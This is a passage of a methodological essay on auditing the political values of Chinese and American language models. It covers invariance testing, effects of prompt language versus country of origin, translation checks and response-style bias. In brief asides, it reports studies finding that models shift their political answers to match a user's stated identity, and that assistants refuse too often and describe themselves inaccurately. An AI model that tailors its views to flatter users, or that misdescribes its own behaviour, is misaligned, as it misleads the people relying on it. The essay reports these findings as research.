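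Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023; first published online in 2021) that a failed invariance test need not mean that people in different countries understand the items differently, because a scale with fixed ends can cause the failure by itself. Welzel explains in *Measurement Equivalence?* that as a country's average approaches either end of a scale, correlations between items have less room to vary, and the construct looks less coherent.

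The maximum correlation between two yes-or-no questions depends on how many people say yes to each. If 45 per cent of people in one country say yes to the first and 60 per cent to the second, the correlation can't exceed 0.74, even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second. If the figures in another country are 5 and 20 per cent, also 15 points apart, the maximum is 0.46. A researcher who compares these two correlations might conclude that the questions measure the same attitude in one country but not in the other, even though both populations answer as consistently as the percentages allow.

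In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) objected that Welzel and his co-authors had not given enough theoretical grounds for treating values as formative, and that their arithmetic overlooked a type of factor analysis made for ordered categories. This method assumes a continuous attitude behind the answers and estimates the points at which people switch from one answer to the next. It can recover a strong relationship even when nearly everyone has picked the lowest option. They also objected that validating an index by its links to other variables presupposes that its scores are comparable. A second reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, conceded that factor analysis misleads when the data violate its assumptions, but showed with simulations and with the "choice" items that links in the expected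 direction can still be biased.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream*. They presented a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance, and argued that non-invariance does not weaken an index's power to explain and predict. Their main target was the mainstream version of the test.

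The arithmetic shows that a failed test does not prove that two groups understand a question differently, but it gives no reason to assume that their averages are comparable. The proposed alternative, checking an index against external measures such as democracy or wealth, does not help in an audit of models from two countries. Across 100 countries, the check is demanding because the index has to rise and fall with those measures in many places. With only China and the United States, any score that separates the two groups of models will correlate perfectly with every other difference between the countries, from censorship laws to time zones. The useful external evidence for a model is how it behaves in other tasks.

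### Models as respondents

The kind of invariance an auditor needs depends on which groups the auditor compares. A claim that a Chinese model answers more like Americans than like Chinese people requires the items to work the same way in models and in humans. If the claim is that Chinese models score higher than American ones, the items only need to work the same way in the two groups of models. Most published tests examine invariance between models and humans.

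Either test needs a sample of respondents, but it is unclear what counts as a respondent. Sühr and colleagues note that some researchers treat a model as one individual and others treat it as a population from which each run draws a person. Repeated runs of a model differ only through random sampling, so a thousand runs give a very precise measurement of one respondent, not the thousand respondents that the second view implies. If the auditor puts each item in a fresh conversation, the answers to any two items in the same "run" are independent. Their expected covariance is zero, so factor analysis has no shared variation to analyze.

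Treating each model as one respondent avoids this problem but leaves too few respondents. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 has six items for each moral concern. To fit one concern in one country, an auditor must estimate 18 numbers (six loadings, six intercepts and six error variances) from ten models. Several of those models may also share a developer, or even a base model. Thousands of models are available for download, but Sühr and colleagues observe that many of the about 4,500 entries on one public leaderboard derive from very few originals.

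Researchers have tried to create variation in a model's answers with personas, short descriptions of a fictional person for the model to imitate. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave 100 personas and a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all since superseded. The personas made it possible to run a factor analysis for each model. Without them or another way to create variation, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. The table gives the CFI for three versions of the human personality structure, from the runs in which the model saw its earlier answers.

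| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three sub-factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Humans | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

No model came near 0.95, so the researchers could not begin the multi-group test. Comparing loadings across groups makes no sense when the structure fits none of them. People didn't reach 0.95 in these versions either, and GPT-4 did about as well as they did on the simplest one. (The human figure in the last column comes from a different questionnaire.) Adding three sub-factors improved the fit for human answers but worsened it for GPT-4. When the analysis also allowed for a general tendency to agree, the fit for human answers became acceptable or nearly so, but the software found no solution for any model.

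This problem did not show up in Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, which was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people.

Assigning a persona also changes what is measured. Telling a model that it is a vegan who practises yoga shows how it portrays such a person, but two models could portray people identically and still give different answers without a persona. For country comparisons, the answers given without a persona are usually the ones that matter.

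In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues examine one item from the same questionnaire, on being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36 per cent of the variation in the answers. In 100 runs of the same older version of GPT-4, without personas, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6 per cent, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because the answers never varied. They conclude that researchers should stop treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits, and should develop tests for models instead.

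They add that invariance between models can't be assumed either. Training a model on legal questions raises its average on a broad knowledge test, but that doesn't mean its general intelligence has risen. Political questionnaires have the same weakness. Training a model on approved answers about Taiwan will raise its total score on a nationalism scale, even if its answers about every other country's borders stay the same.

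Writing new items for models does not remove the difficulty. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers, and put each to 25 models 30 times. He treated the 25 models as his sample and gave the repeated runs no extra weight. In the analysis, 240 of the items produced five factors, which were almost the same in the two halves of the data. Yet the factor model fit poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.53 for the strict version and 0.65 for a looser one. Contreras considers this normal for broad traits and relies on the replication instead. That is reasonable with so few models, but it leaves no basis for testing whether factor loadings are equal between countries.

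His study also includes an external check that a two-country comparison lacks. He had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary writing on the same five traits, and the average correlation between a model's description of itself and those ratings was 0.09. When he measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of statements to agree with, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the statements. These are traits of style and caution, not political values, but the results suggest that a model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it will write about politics.

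### Checking items one by one

An auditor with ten models per country can still look at the gap item by item before trusting the total, as the first table illustrates. Suppose Chinese models score higher than American ones by 0, 0.1, 0 and 1.5 points on four items about national loyalty. The average gap is 0.4, but it falls to 0.03 without the last item. The auditor has found a difference on one question and has no evidence of a general difference in loyalty.

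Survey researchers would say that this item shows differential item functioning, and they would often delete it. Deleting it could be a mistake in a search for an origin imprint. Sokolov's item on homosexuality functioned differently across groups because the groups really differed on that subject. Similarly, a question about Taiwan may stand out because a developer trained the model to answer it in a particular way, or because it contains an ambiguous word. The auditor can't tell which from the covariances, but can ask more questions.

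Measurement invariance is easier to investigate in models than in people because a model can answer the same question any number of times without remembering it. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can also change one feature of a test and observe the effect on the same model. If the Taiwan question stands out, the auditor can reword it or replace Taiwan with a disputed island elsewhere. If the gap remains after every rewording and disappears only when the territory changes, the auditor can report a difference in positions on Taiwan, but should not present it as a score for nationalism.

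## Prompt language and translation

To separate the effect of a model's country from that of the prompt's language, an auditor has to ask Chinese and American models the same questions in both English and Chinese, and the questions have to mean the same thing in both languages.

### An experiment with both languages and both origins

Lim and Röttger gave four models writing tasks in two languages. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 60 issues, 30 about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones. They phrased each issue in three ways and inserted each version into 100 typical chatbot requests, such as asking for a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. With both languages, this made 36,000 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once, at temperature 0. Two of the models were American, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3,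 and two were Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer models.

Each text received one of six labels: only favourable to the issue, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, only critical, or a refusal. People labelled 500 of the texts, half in each language. Lim and Röttger used those labels to compare six models as judges, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the rest. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. A judge that was much worse in Chinese could have created a false language effect. The similar scores make this less likely but don't rule it out, because the judge could still err towards "favourable" in one language and "critical" in the other.

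Lim and Röttger then measured how far apart two sets of labels were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q) / 2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ p_k log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log(q_k / m_k)

where k runs over the six labels. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. With only two labels, a shift from 50 to 80 per cent gives about 0.07 with base-2 logarithms and 0.05 with natural ones. The measure has no sign, so it shows that two groups of texts differ but not which group is more favourable.

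The origin effect is the divergence between American and Chinese models on each issue in the same language. The language effect is the divergence between English and Chinese prompts on each issue for models of the same origin. The average divergence was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and small compared with the variation between issues. The test also treats all 240 values as independent, although they come from the same 60 issues.

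The results for single issues are more informative than the averages.

| Issue | Origin effect | Language effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
| China's approach to Covid-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.088 | 0.224 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.099 | 0.091 |
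| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| US sports governance | 0.029 | 0.088 |

The prompt's language had a larger effect than the model's country of origin on 19 of the 30 issues about China, while origin had the larger effect on 20 of the 30 issues about the United States. The two effects differed significantly on 19 of the 60 issues, when about three would be expected by chance. Language had the larger effect on 11 of those 19 issues and origin on eight.

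Lim and Röttger conclude that language matters most on China-related issues, "particularly those involving sovereignty, governance, and human rights". Their figures support this for governance, but on Tibet and the Uyghurs, the clearest cases of sovereignty and human rights on the list, origin had more than twice the effect of language. These two issues also had the largest origin effects of all 60. Chinese origin therefore has a much larger effect on a few subjects than the average of 0.0559 suggests.

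### Splitting a gap into origin and language

The next table gives the share of texts on China-related issues that were wholly favourable, averaged over the two models from each country.

| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| American models | 6.5% | 19.4% |
| Chinese models | 8.6% | 29.9% |

A careless auditor who tests each model in its home language compares 29.9 with 6.5 per cent and reports that Chinese models are 23.4 points more favourable to China. The other two cells show where this gap comes from:

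- Origin, with English held fixed: 8.6 − 6.5 = 2.1 points.
- Language, for American models: 19.4 − 6.5 = 12.9 points.
- Interaction, the part that appears only when a Chinese model gets a Chinese prompt: 29.9 − 19.4 − 8.6 + 6.5 = 8.4 points.

More than half of the reported gap comes from a change that American models also show. The origin effect is 2.1 points in English and 2.1 + 8.4 = 10.5 points in Chinese. An auditor should report both figures, because their average, 6.3 points, is far from the effect in either language.

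The interaction between model origin and prompt language looks larger in percentage points than in odds ratios. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese raises the share of favourable texts by 12.9 points for American models and 21.3 points for Chinese models, a 65 per cent larger shift. The odds, which are the ratio of favourable texts to all others, rise from 0.070 to 0.241 for American models, a factor of about 3.5, and from 0.094 to 0.427 for Chinese models, a factor of about 4.5. The second factor is only about 30 per cent larger. If the odds had risen by a factor of 3.5 for both groups, 24.6 per cent of the Chinese models' texts would have been favourable when prompted in Chinese. Adding the origin and language effects to the 6.5 per cent for American models prompted in English gives 21.5 per cent, which is 3.1 points lower. Of the 8.4 points of interaction, these 3.1 come from the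 choice of scale, and 5.3 remain on either scale.

Even this remainder is uncertain, since each group has only two models.

| Model | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 23.2 | 6.2 |

Chinese prompts change the results of both Chinese models more than those of either American model when the change is measured in percentage points. In odds ratios, however, GPT-4o-mini's results change more than DeepSeek-V3's, so the models no longer divide by country. The evidence for an origin effect in English is no stronger. The effect comes from DeepSeek-V3, which wrote favourable texts 10.9 per cent of the time, while Qwen 3 wrote them slightly less often than Llama 3.3.

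The split also depends on which labels the auditor counts. When the auditor counts texts that are mostly or wholly critical of the China-related issue, the careless comparison gives 36.6 per cent for American models in English and 12.8 per cent for Chinese models in Chinese. This gap of 23.8 points is almost as large as the gap in praise, but 6.0 points of it come from origin, 11.3 from language and 6.5 from the interaction. Origin therefore accounts for a quarter of this gap, compared with less than a tenth of the gap in praise. In English, these Chinese models differ from American ones mainly in criticising China less.

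### Questionnaires and practical questions

The language effect also appears in survey answers. In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey items to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3, asking each item 300 times in each language. They used the wording of the survey's own questionnaires for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, so the models answered in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese.

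Researchers combined each model's answer distributions for all items in a given language into one list of probabilities, then plotted the lists so that similar ones lay close together. The points clustered more by language than by model. When a Chinese and an American model both answered in English, their answers were more similar to each other than either model's were to its own answers in Chinese. A minority of items with large shifts produced this separation. On most items, the divergence between languages was close to zero, so a general claim about how language affects the models' values would describe few of the questions.

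Models gave nearly the same answers in simplified and traditional characters. Han and Liu's result thus gives no sign that text from mainland China and text from Taiwan pull a model in different directions, even though the two places have very different media and censorship laws. The evidence is weak, however, because the simplified version lacks some sensitive questions that the survey did not ask mainland respondents. The script did matter in another part of the study, where Han and Liu showed models a short argument before the question. Conservative arguments moved the answers most in English and least in simplified Chinese, liberal arguments did the reverse, and traditional Chinese mostly lay in between.

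One reason for such shifts may be that the model assumes a country when the question doesn't name one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. They ran each prompt alone, with an instruction to be helpful, and with an instruction to give a single answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 answers described, and a second annotator agreed on 83 per cent of a sample of 150.

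Without added instructions, many answers stayed general or compared several countries. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the answers to English prompts described the American system, and 53.3 per cent of the answers to Chinese prompts described the Chinese one. All seven models shifted towards the country associated with the prompt language. The models' origin made little difference, and its effect was the opposite of what is usually expected. With English prompts, Chinese models chose the American system more often than American models did (81.1 against 69.6 per cent). With Chinese prompts, American models chose the Chinese system more often than Chinese models did (58.8 against 46.1 per cent).

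If a questionnaire item doesn't name a country, the prompt language may change which country it refers to. A question about whether "the courts" should have more power may refer to American courts in English and Chinese courts in Chinese. The auditor can reduce the ambiguity by naming the country in every version, and can ask about both countries in both languages.

### Artefact or real property?

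One argument for treating a language effect as a measurement artefact is that the prompt's language can change which country the model assumes the question is about. If a model describes Chinese courts in one language and American courts in the other, the two answers don't contradict each other, and the score changes because the answers are about different countries.

The language of a prompt may also suggest who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models answered political questionnaires and only the user's stated identity varied. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of items on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. The experiment did not vary the language, but a model that adapts to its audience could also treat a prompt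 in Chinese as a clue about the user.

Part of the shift towards China under Chinese prompts may reflect a general tendency to write more one-sided texts in Chinese. In Lim and Röttger's data, American models wrote wholly favourable texts on about 10 per cent of the prompts about US-related issues in English and 17 per cent in Chinese. For Chinese models the share rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Greater friendliness to China alone would not explain these increases. This evidence is limited, however, because some of the "US-related" issues, such as panda diplomacy and cooperation between China and Russia, are largely about China. Language also changes scores unrelated to politics. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models scored on average 8.2 per cent higher on an extraversion scale in Russian than in English.

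However, people who write to a chatbot in Chinese do receive these answers, so the shift is part of what an auditor is measuring if the aim is to learn what political content a product delivers to its users. The shift is also too regular to dismiss as noise or bad translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This popular 62-statement quiz scores respondents on an economic and a social axis. They found 13 shifts between languages that did not depend on a few particular items. The 11 most robust were more than twice as large as their standard deviation over repeated runs. When they replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, 12 of the 13 shifts kept their direction and remained robust.

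Their results show that an audit's conclusion about how a Chinese model compares with its competitors can depend on the prompt language. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the only Chinese model in the panel, barely changed between languages, but the other models' scores did. In English, Qwen was the most left-wing of the five on economic questions, at −6.3 on an axis where negative scores are left-wing. In French it was only the fourth most left-wing, although its score differed by just 0.3. Between four and five of the ten pairs of models swapped order when the language changed from English, though some of those pairs were so close in English that their order meant little.

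Not every change of language has such effects. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used 239 statements from voting advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Across six models, they found significant differences between languages on only a few policy issues, such as environmental protection. They had first excluded nine other models whose answers were not robust enough, which probably removed some unstable shifts along with the noise. It is also unclear whether newer models are less sensitive to language. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's position on the economic axis differed by 4.8 units between English and French, while GPT-5.2's differed by 1.7 units in the opposite direction. But they cite a study of seven open models in which larger models differed significantly between more pairs of languages.

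Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that an audit measures a model's position in a given language and on a given instrument, and that the model has no position independent of language. This seems right for claims about what users see. A claim about origin doesn't require the auditor to settle whether the 12.9 points in the table above are an artefact or a real property. American models show them too, so they can't be an imprint of Chinese origin, even if Chinese state media in the training text helped to cause them. An imprint could appear in the origin effect within each language or in the interaction between origin and prompt language, and translation errors distort the interaction most.

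### Translating the questions

Large international surveys usually rely on team translation. Two translators work independently, a reviewer discusses both versions with them, and an adjudicator decides on the final wording, which native speakers then test. Comparing two versions reveals ambiguities that a single translator would settle without noticing. A cheaper method starts from a machine translation. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey of people in several European countries, used software to translate its English questionnaire into five languages, and native-speaking experts then reviewed and edited the translations.

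To check a finished translation by back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the original translates the text back, and the researcher compares the result with the original. In *RealityTest* (2026), a separate call to the translating model produced the back-translation without access to the original, and one of the researchers reviewed every item. Auditors can also automate the comparison by computing how many words the original and the back-translation share. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) did this and found noticeably lower overlap for Zulu than for languages with more training text.

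Back-translation catches lost or added content, but it can miss a term that has no equivalent. In American English, a liberal is on the left, whereas the French word *libéral* usually describes a supporter of free markets. If the first translator writes *libéral*, the second will probably write "liberal", and the item passes although French readers understand it differently. The Chinese word *xuanchuan* covers both "propaganda" and "publicity" and need not be negative, so a question about government propaganda can be harsher in English than in Chinese, whichever English word the back-translator picks.

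Translation can also easily lose register, the level of formality and the setting that a phrase suggests. Lim and Röttger, who translated their issues by hand, used *zhiguo zhi dao* for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance". It literally means "the way of governing a country" and is more elevated than "approach". For China's approach to Covid-19 they used *jucuo*, a word for measures that is common in official announcements. These two issues had the second- and third-largest language effects of the 60. The wording may have contributed to these effects, which an auditor could test by repeating the prompts with plainer Chinese phrases.

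Bladon and Bent had Anthropic's Claude translate their invented disputes into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and into French in the style of the agency AFP. The Chinese version therefore differs in language and also resembles state media, and either could change a model's answer. Adding a version in plain Chinese and one in English in the style of Xinhua's English service would separate the two effects. Bladon and Bent also warn of circularity, because the translating model's tendencies may correlate with those of the models under test.

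Translation errors can greatly affect results on tests with right answers. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites an analysis of a knowledge test translated into Spanish, in which a significant share of the models' mistakes came from ambiguous answer options, mistranslated technical terms and lost cues about what answer was expected. The evidence is more reassuring for political statements. Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 Political Compass statements for changes of meaning between the English and official Spanish versions, and flagged ten. Those ten accounted for 17 per cent of the total movement between the two languages on the economic axis and 22 per cent on the social axis, not much more than their share of the questionnaire. Leaving them out did not reverse any of the robust shifts.

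Individual results were less stable than the overall pattern. With the official translations, Qwen 2.5 was 0.3 units further left in Spanish than in French, but with the machine translations it was 1.1 units further right. An auditor who reports a small shift in one model should therefore repeat the test with a second, independent translation.

### Testing translated items one by one

A statistical test for differential item functioning can find items that a reviewer overlooks. An item shows differential item functioning if respondents with the same level of the trait answer it differently depending on their group or, here, the language. If a model gets fewer answers right overall in Swahili than in English, even perfectly translated items look harder in Swahili. Researchers therefore use anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both languages, to put the other items on a common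 scale.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to two translated benchmarks, with about 100 openly available models as respondents. Their items test ability, not values. One benchmark consists of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the other of 400 multiple-choice questions on many subjects in seven. They assumed that model i solves item j with the probability

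P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability and b_j the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. For the mathematics problems, the test went as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every item separately in each language.
2. Rank the items by difficulty in each language, and choose as anchors the quarter whose rank varies least across languages. This gave 63 anchors.
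3. Use the anchors to put the English difficulties and those of the other language on the same scale.
4. For each of the other 187 items, calculate the difference in difficulty that remains, Δb.
5. Compare Δb with its standard error to see whether it could be due to chance.
6. Correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about nine of 187 perfectly translated items would fail by accident. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a stricter threshold, so that on average no more than 5 per cent of the flagged items are false alarms.

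Suppose the anchors are on average 0.4 units harder in Chinese than in English. An item with a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 1.6 in Chinese has a raw difference of 1.4. Subtracting the 0.4 that applies to the language as a whole leaves a Δb of 1.0. With a standard error of 0.3, this is much larger than chance would be expected to produce. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving the item in English would have a 27 per cent chance after a shift of that size.

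Dhar and colleagues found that, on average across languages, 48 per cent of the tested mathematics items and 32 per cent of the multiple-choice items functioned differently than in English. The multiple-choice figure was 26 per cent for Chinese and 69 per cent for Swahili. Items on science, technology and mathematics differed most often, at 45 per cent, and those on the humanities least often, at 24 per cent. Cultural content therefore can't be the whole explanation, and an auditor can't assume that a dry, technical statement will function the same way across languages.

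The same logic works for attitudes if b_j is the level of the trait at which a respondent is as likely to agree as disagree. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) reports such a test on a survey of people in two languages. Two of the attitude items functioned differently in the English version. When the researchers let the parameters for these two items differ between languages, as partial invariance allows, the estimates for the remaining items hardly changed.

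Like the alignment method, this test goes wrong if most items share a bias, because the researcher picks the anchors in step 2 from the same answers being tested. If most statements in a questionnaire became more favourable to the state when translated into Chinese, the test would flag the few correct translations. For a political questionnaire, it is safer to choose the anchors beforehand from statements with concrete, uncontroversial wording that several translators render the same way.

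An auditor with only ten models per country can't estimate item difficulties precisely, but can still calculate how much each item shifts between the languages and subtract the average shift of the anchor items. If the remaining shift is the same in Chinese and American models, the likely cause is a translation problem, which cancels out when the auditor compares the two groups in the same language. If the shift appears only in Chinese models, translation alone is a poor explanation, because the American models received the same text. The auditor should then reword the item before calling the difference an imprint of the country of origin, since models with different training may also interpret an ambiguous word differently.

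### A third language

English and Chinese are each the home language of one of the two groups, so neither gives a neutral comparison. With only two languages, it is also unclear why the origin effect changes with the prompt language. In Lim and Röttger's data, the origin effect on wholly favourable texts was 2.1 points in English and 10.5 in Chinese. Chinese prompts may enlarge a small difference between the groups, or English prompts may hide a large one, for instance because all developers train their models on similar English dialogues.

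A third language that is foreign to both groups can help decide between these explanations. If an auditor added Spanish and found an origin effect of about 2 points, Chinese would be the exception, and most of the imprint would be tied to that language. If the effect were about 10 points, English would be the exception, and an audit in English alone would understate the imprint for most of the world's users. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but little in English, Spanish and Arabic, which fits the first pattern.

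The choice of language depends on the countries being compared. Bladon and Bent found that all four of their Chinese models were less favourable to China in French than in English, but French is the home language of one model in their panel, Mistral. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested American models in Danish and Dutch because each language is spoken mainly in one country. They reasoned that answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if a model's values come from Danish text, and American opinion if the values come from post-training, which is mostly in English. Danish also suits an audit of Chinese and American models because neither government has much reason to publish in it.

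However, Rystrøm and colleagues found that models answered less consistently than human samples in every language, and especially outside English. They dropped the Llama and Mistral models after preliminary trials because these either failed to follow the instructions or answered in English regardless of the prompt's language. Random inconsistency makes an origin effect harder to detect, so a null result in Danish is weaker evidence than one in English unless the auditor repeats each question more times in Danish.

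No third language is free of associations. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested which of two contradictory texts in different languages a model relies on. Models from both East and West strongly preferred Chinese texts to Russian ones, and there was some evidence that each group favoured the main language of its own region. Although these results concern the language of a source rather than the question, they are a reason to avoid Russian as the neutral language and to use two or three unrelated languages instead of one. An origin effect of similar size in Spanish, Danish and Indonesian could hardly come from the associations of any single language.

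## Response style: agreement, extremes and option position

Two models given the same questions in the same language can still score differently because of response style, a tendency to give a certain kind of answer regardless of the item's content.

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If agreement always counts towards support for state authority, Chinese models that agree more readily than American ones will score higher on it. They would also score higher on support for individual liberty if agreement always counted towards that instead.

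Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of a scale, and midpoint responding is a tendency to choose the middle. Their effect on a comparison depends on the models' true positions. Suppose every model's true support for the state is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but models from one country give answers only half as far from the midpoint. They score 3.5 and look less supportive than the others. On a subject where every model's true support is 2, the same response style gives them 2.5, and they look more supportive.

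Models can also choose an answer because of its place in the list. Survey answers usually run in a fixed order, so a model that tends to choose the last option will look more critical if the list ends with "disagree". *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models, all since superseded, on 62 World Values Survey questions and reversed the order of the answers. Every model chose the same answer more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to about twentyfold.

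The wording of the options also affects which answers models choose. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and avoided "rather important" regardless of what it meant. The World Values Survey uses "rather important" for the second-highest answer when it asks how important family is to respondents.

### Separating the trait from the bias

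Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i the respondent's trait level, b_i a bias towards one end of the scale and ε_ij random noise. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement shows a high level of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, on which agreement shows a low level. For support for state authority, "The police should be able to ban protests" is forward-keyed and "People should be free to protest without permission" is reverse-keyed.

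The trait moves the answers to these two statements in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. An auditor can therefore separate them using a respondent's average answer to the forward items, R_f, and to the reverse items, R_r:

trait = m + (R_f − R_r) / 2

bias = (R_f + R_r) / 2 − m

Suppose two models have the same trait level on a scale from 1 to 5 but opposite biases.

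| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True trait | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| True bias | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average on forward items | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Average on reverse items | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Estimated trait | 3 + (3.8 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.2 | 3 + (2.9 − 2.5) / 2 = 3.2 |
| Estimated bias | (3.8 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = +0.6 | (2.9 + 2.5) / 2 − 3 = −0.3 |

An auditor who uses only forward items will find that A scores 0.9 points higher than B. An auditor who uses only reverse items, recoding each answer x as 6 − x, will get 2.6 for A and 3.5 for B, the same gap in the opposite direction. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected total after recoding is θ + (1 − 2p)b. If a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, half of the bias therefore remains, and A scores 3.5 and B scores 3.05.

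### Models differ mainly in bias

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 instruments to 56 post-trained models, 46 with open weights and ten proprietary. Five instruments were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 were questionnaires and choices between gambles that measured willingness to take risks, and 1,507 people had completed them. The researchers treated each model as one respondent, presented each item in a new conversation and set the temperature to 0.

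The main test uses the covariance, across respondents, between average agreement with the forward items and average agreement with the reverse items. This covariance equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. It is negative if respondents differ more in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward items then agree less with the reverse items, and positive if they differ more in bias.

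| Personality trait | Correlation among models | Correlation among people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If the correlation is ρ, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the stable variation between respondents. For neuroticism, this share is 84 per cent among models and 9 per cent among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90 per cent among models and from 9 to 16 per cent among people.

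Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 without those models. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the result either, because the result hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse items without a negation.

The bias also makes questionnaires look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse items, Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency and at −0.41 with people's. A high alpha on a political questionnaire without reverse items is therefore not evidence that the models have stable political values.

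More capable models were less biased, but still biased. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait. On the instruments with both kinds of item, the bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. The human figure is low partly because individuals' biases cancel out when averaged. Compared with the median person on the personality questionnaire, proprietary models were no more biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

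Meyer and colleagues did not compare countries, and the biases in their panel went in both directions. Even if bias is unrelated to origin, it can produce a gap between countries by chance. If the models' biases have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference in average bias between two groups of ten models has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.22 points. With forward items only, about one audit in 14 would then show a gap of more than 0.4 points between countries whose models all had the same trait level. Models from one developer may share a bias, which would make such gaps more common. The risk is also greater in panels like Nguyen and Ahmad's, where the Chinese models were all small and downloaded.

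### Does this apply to political values?

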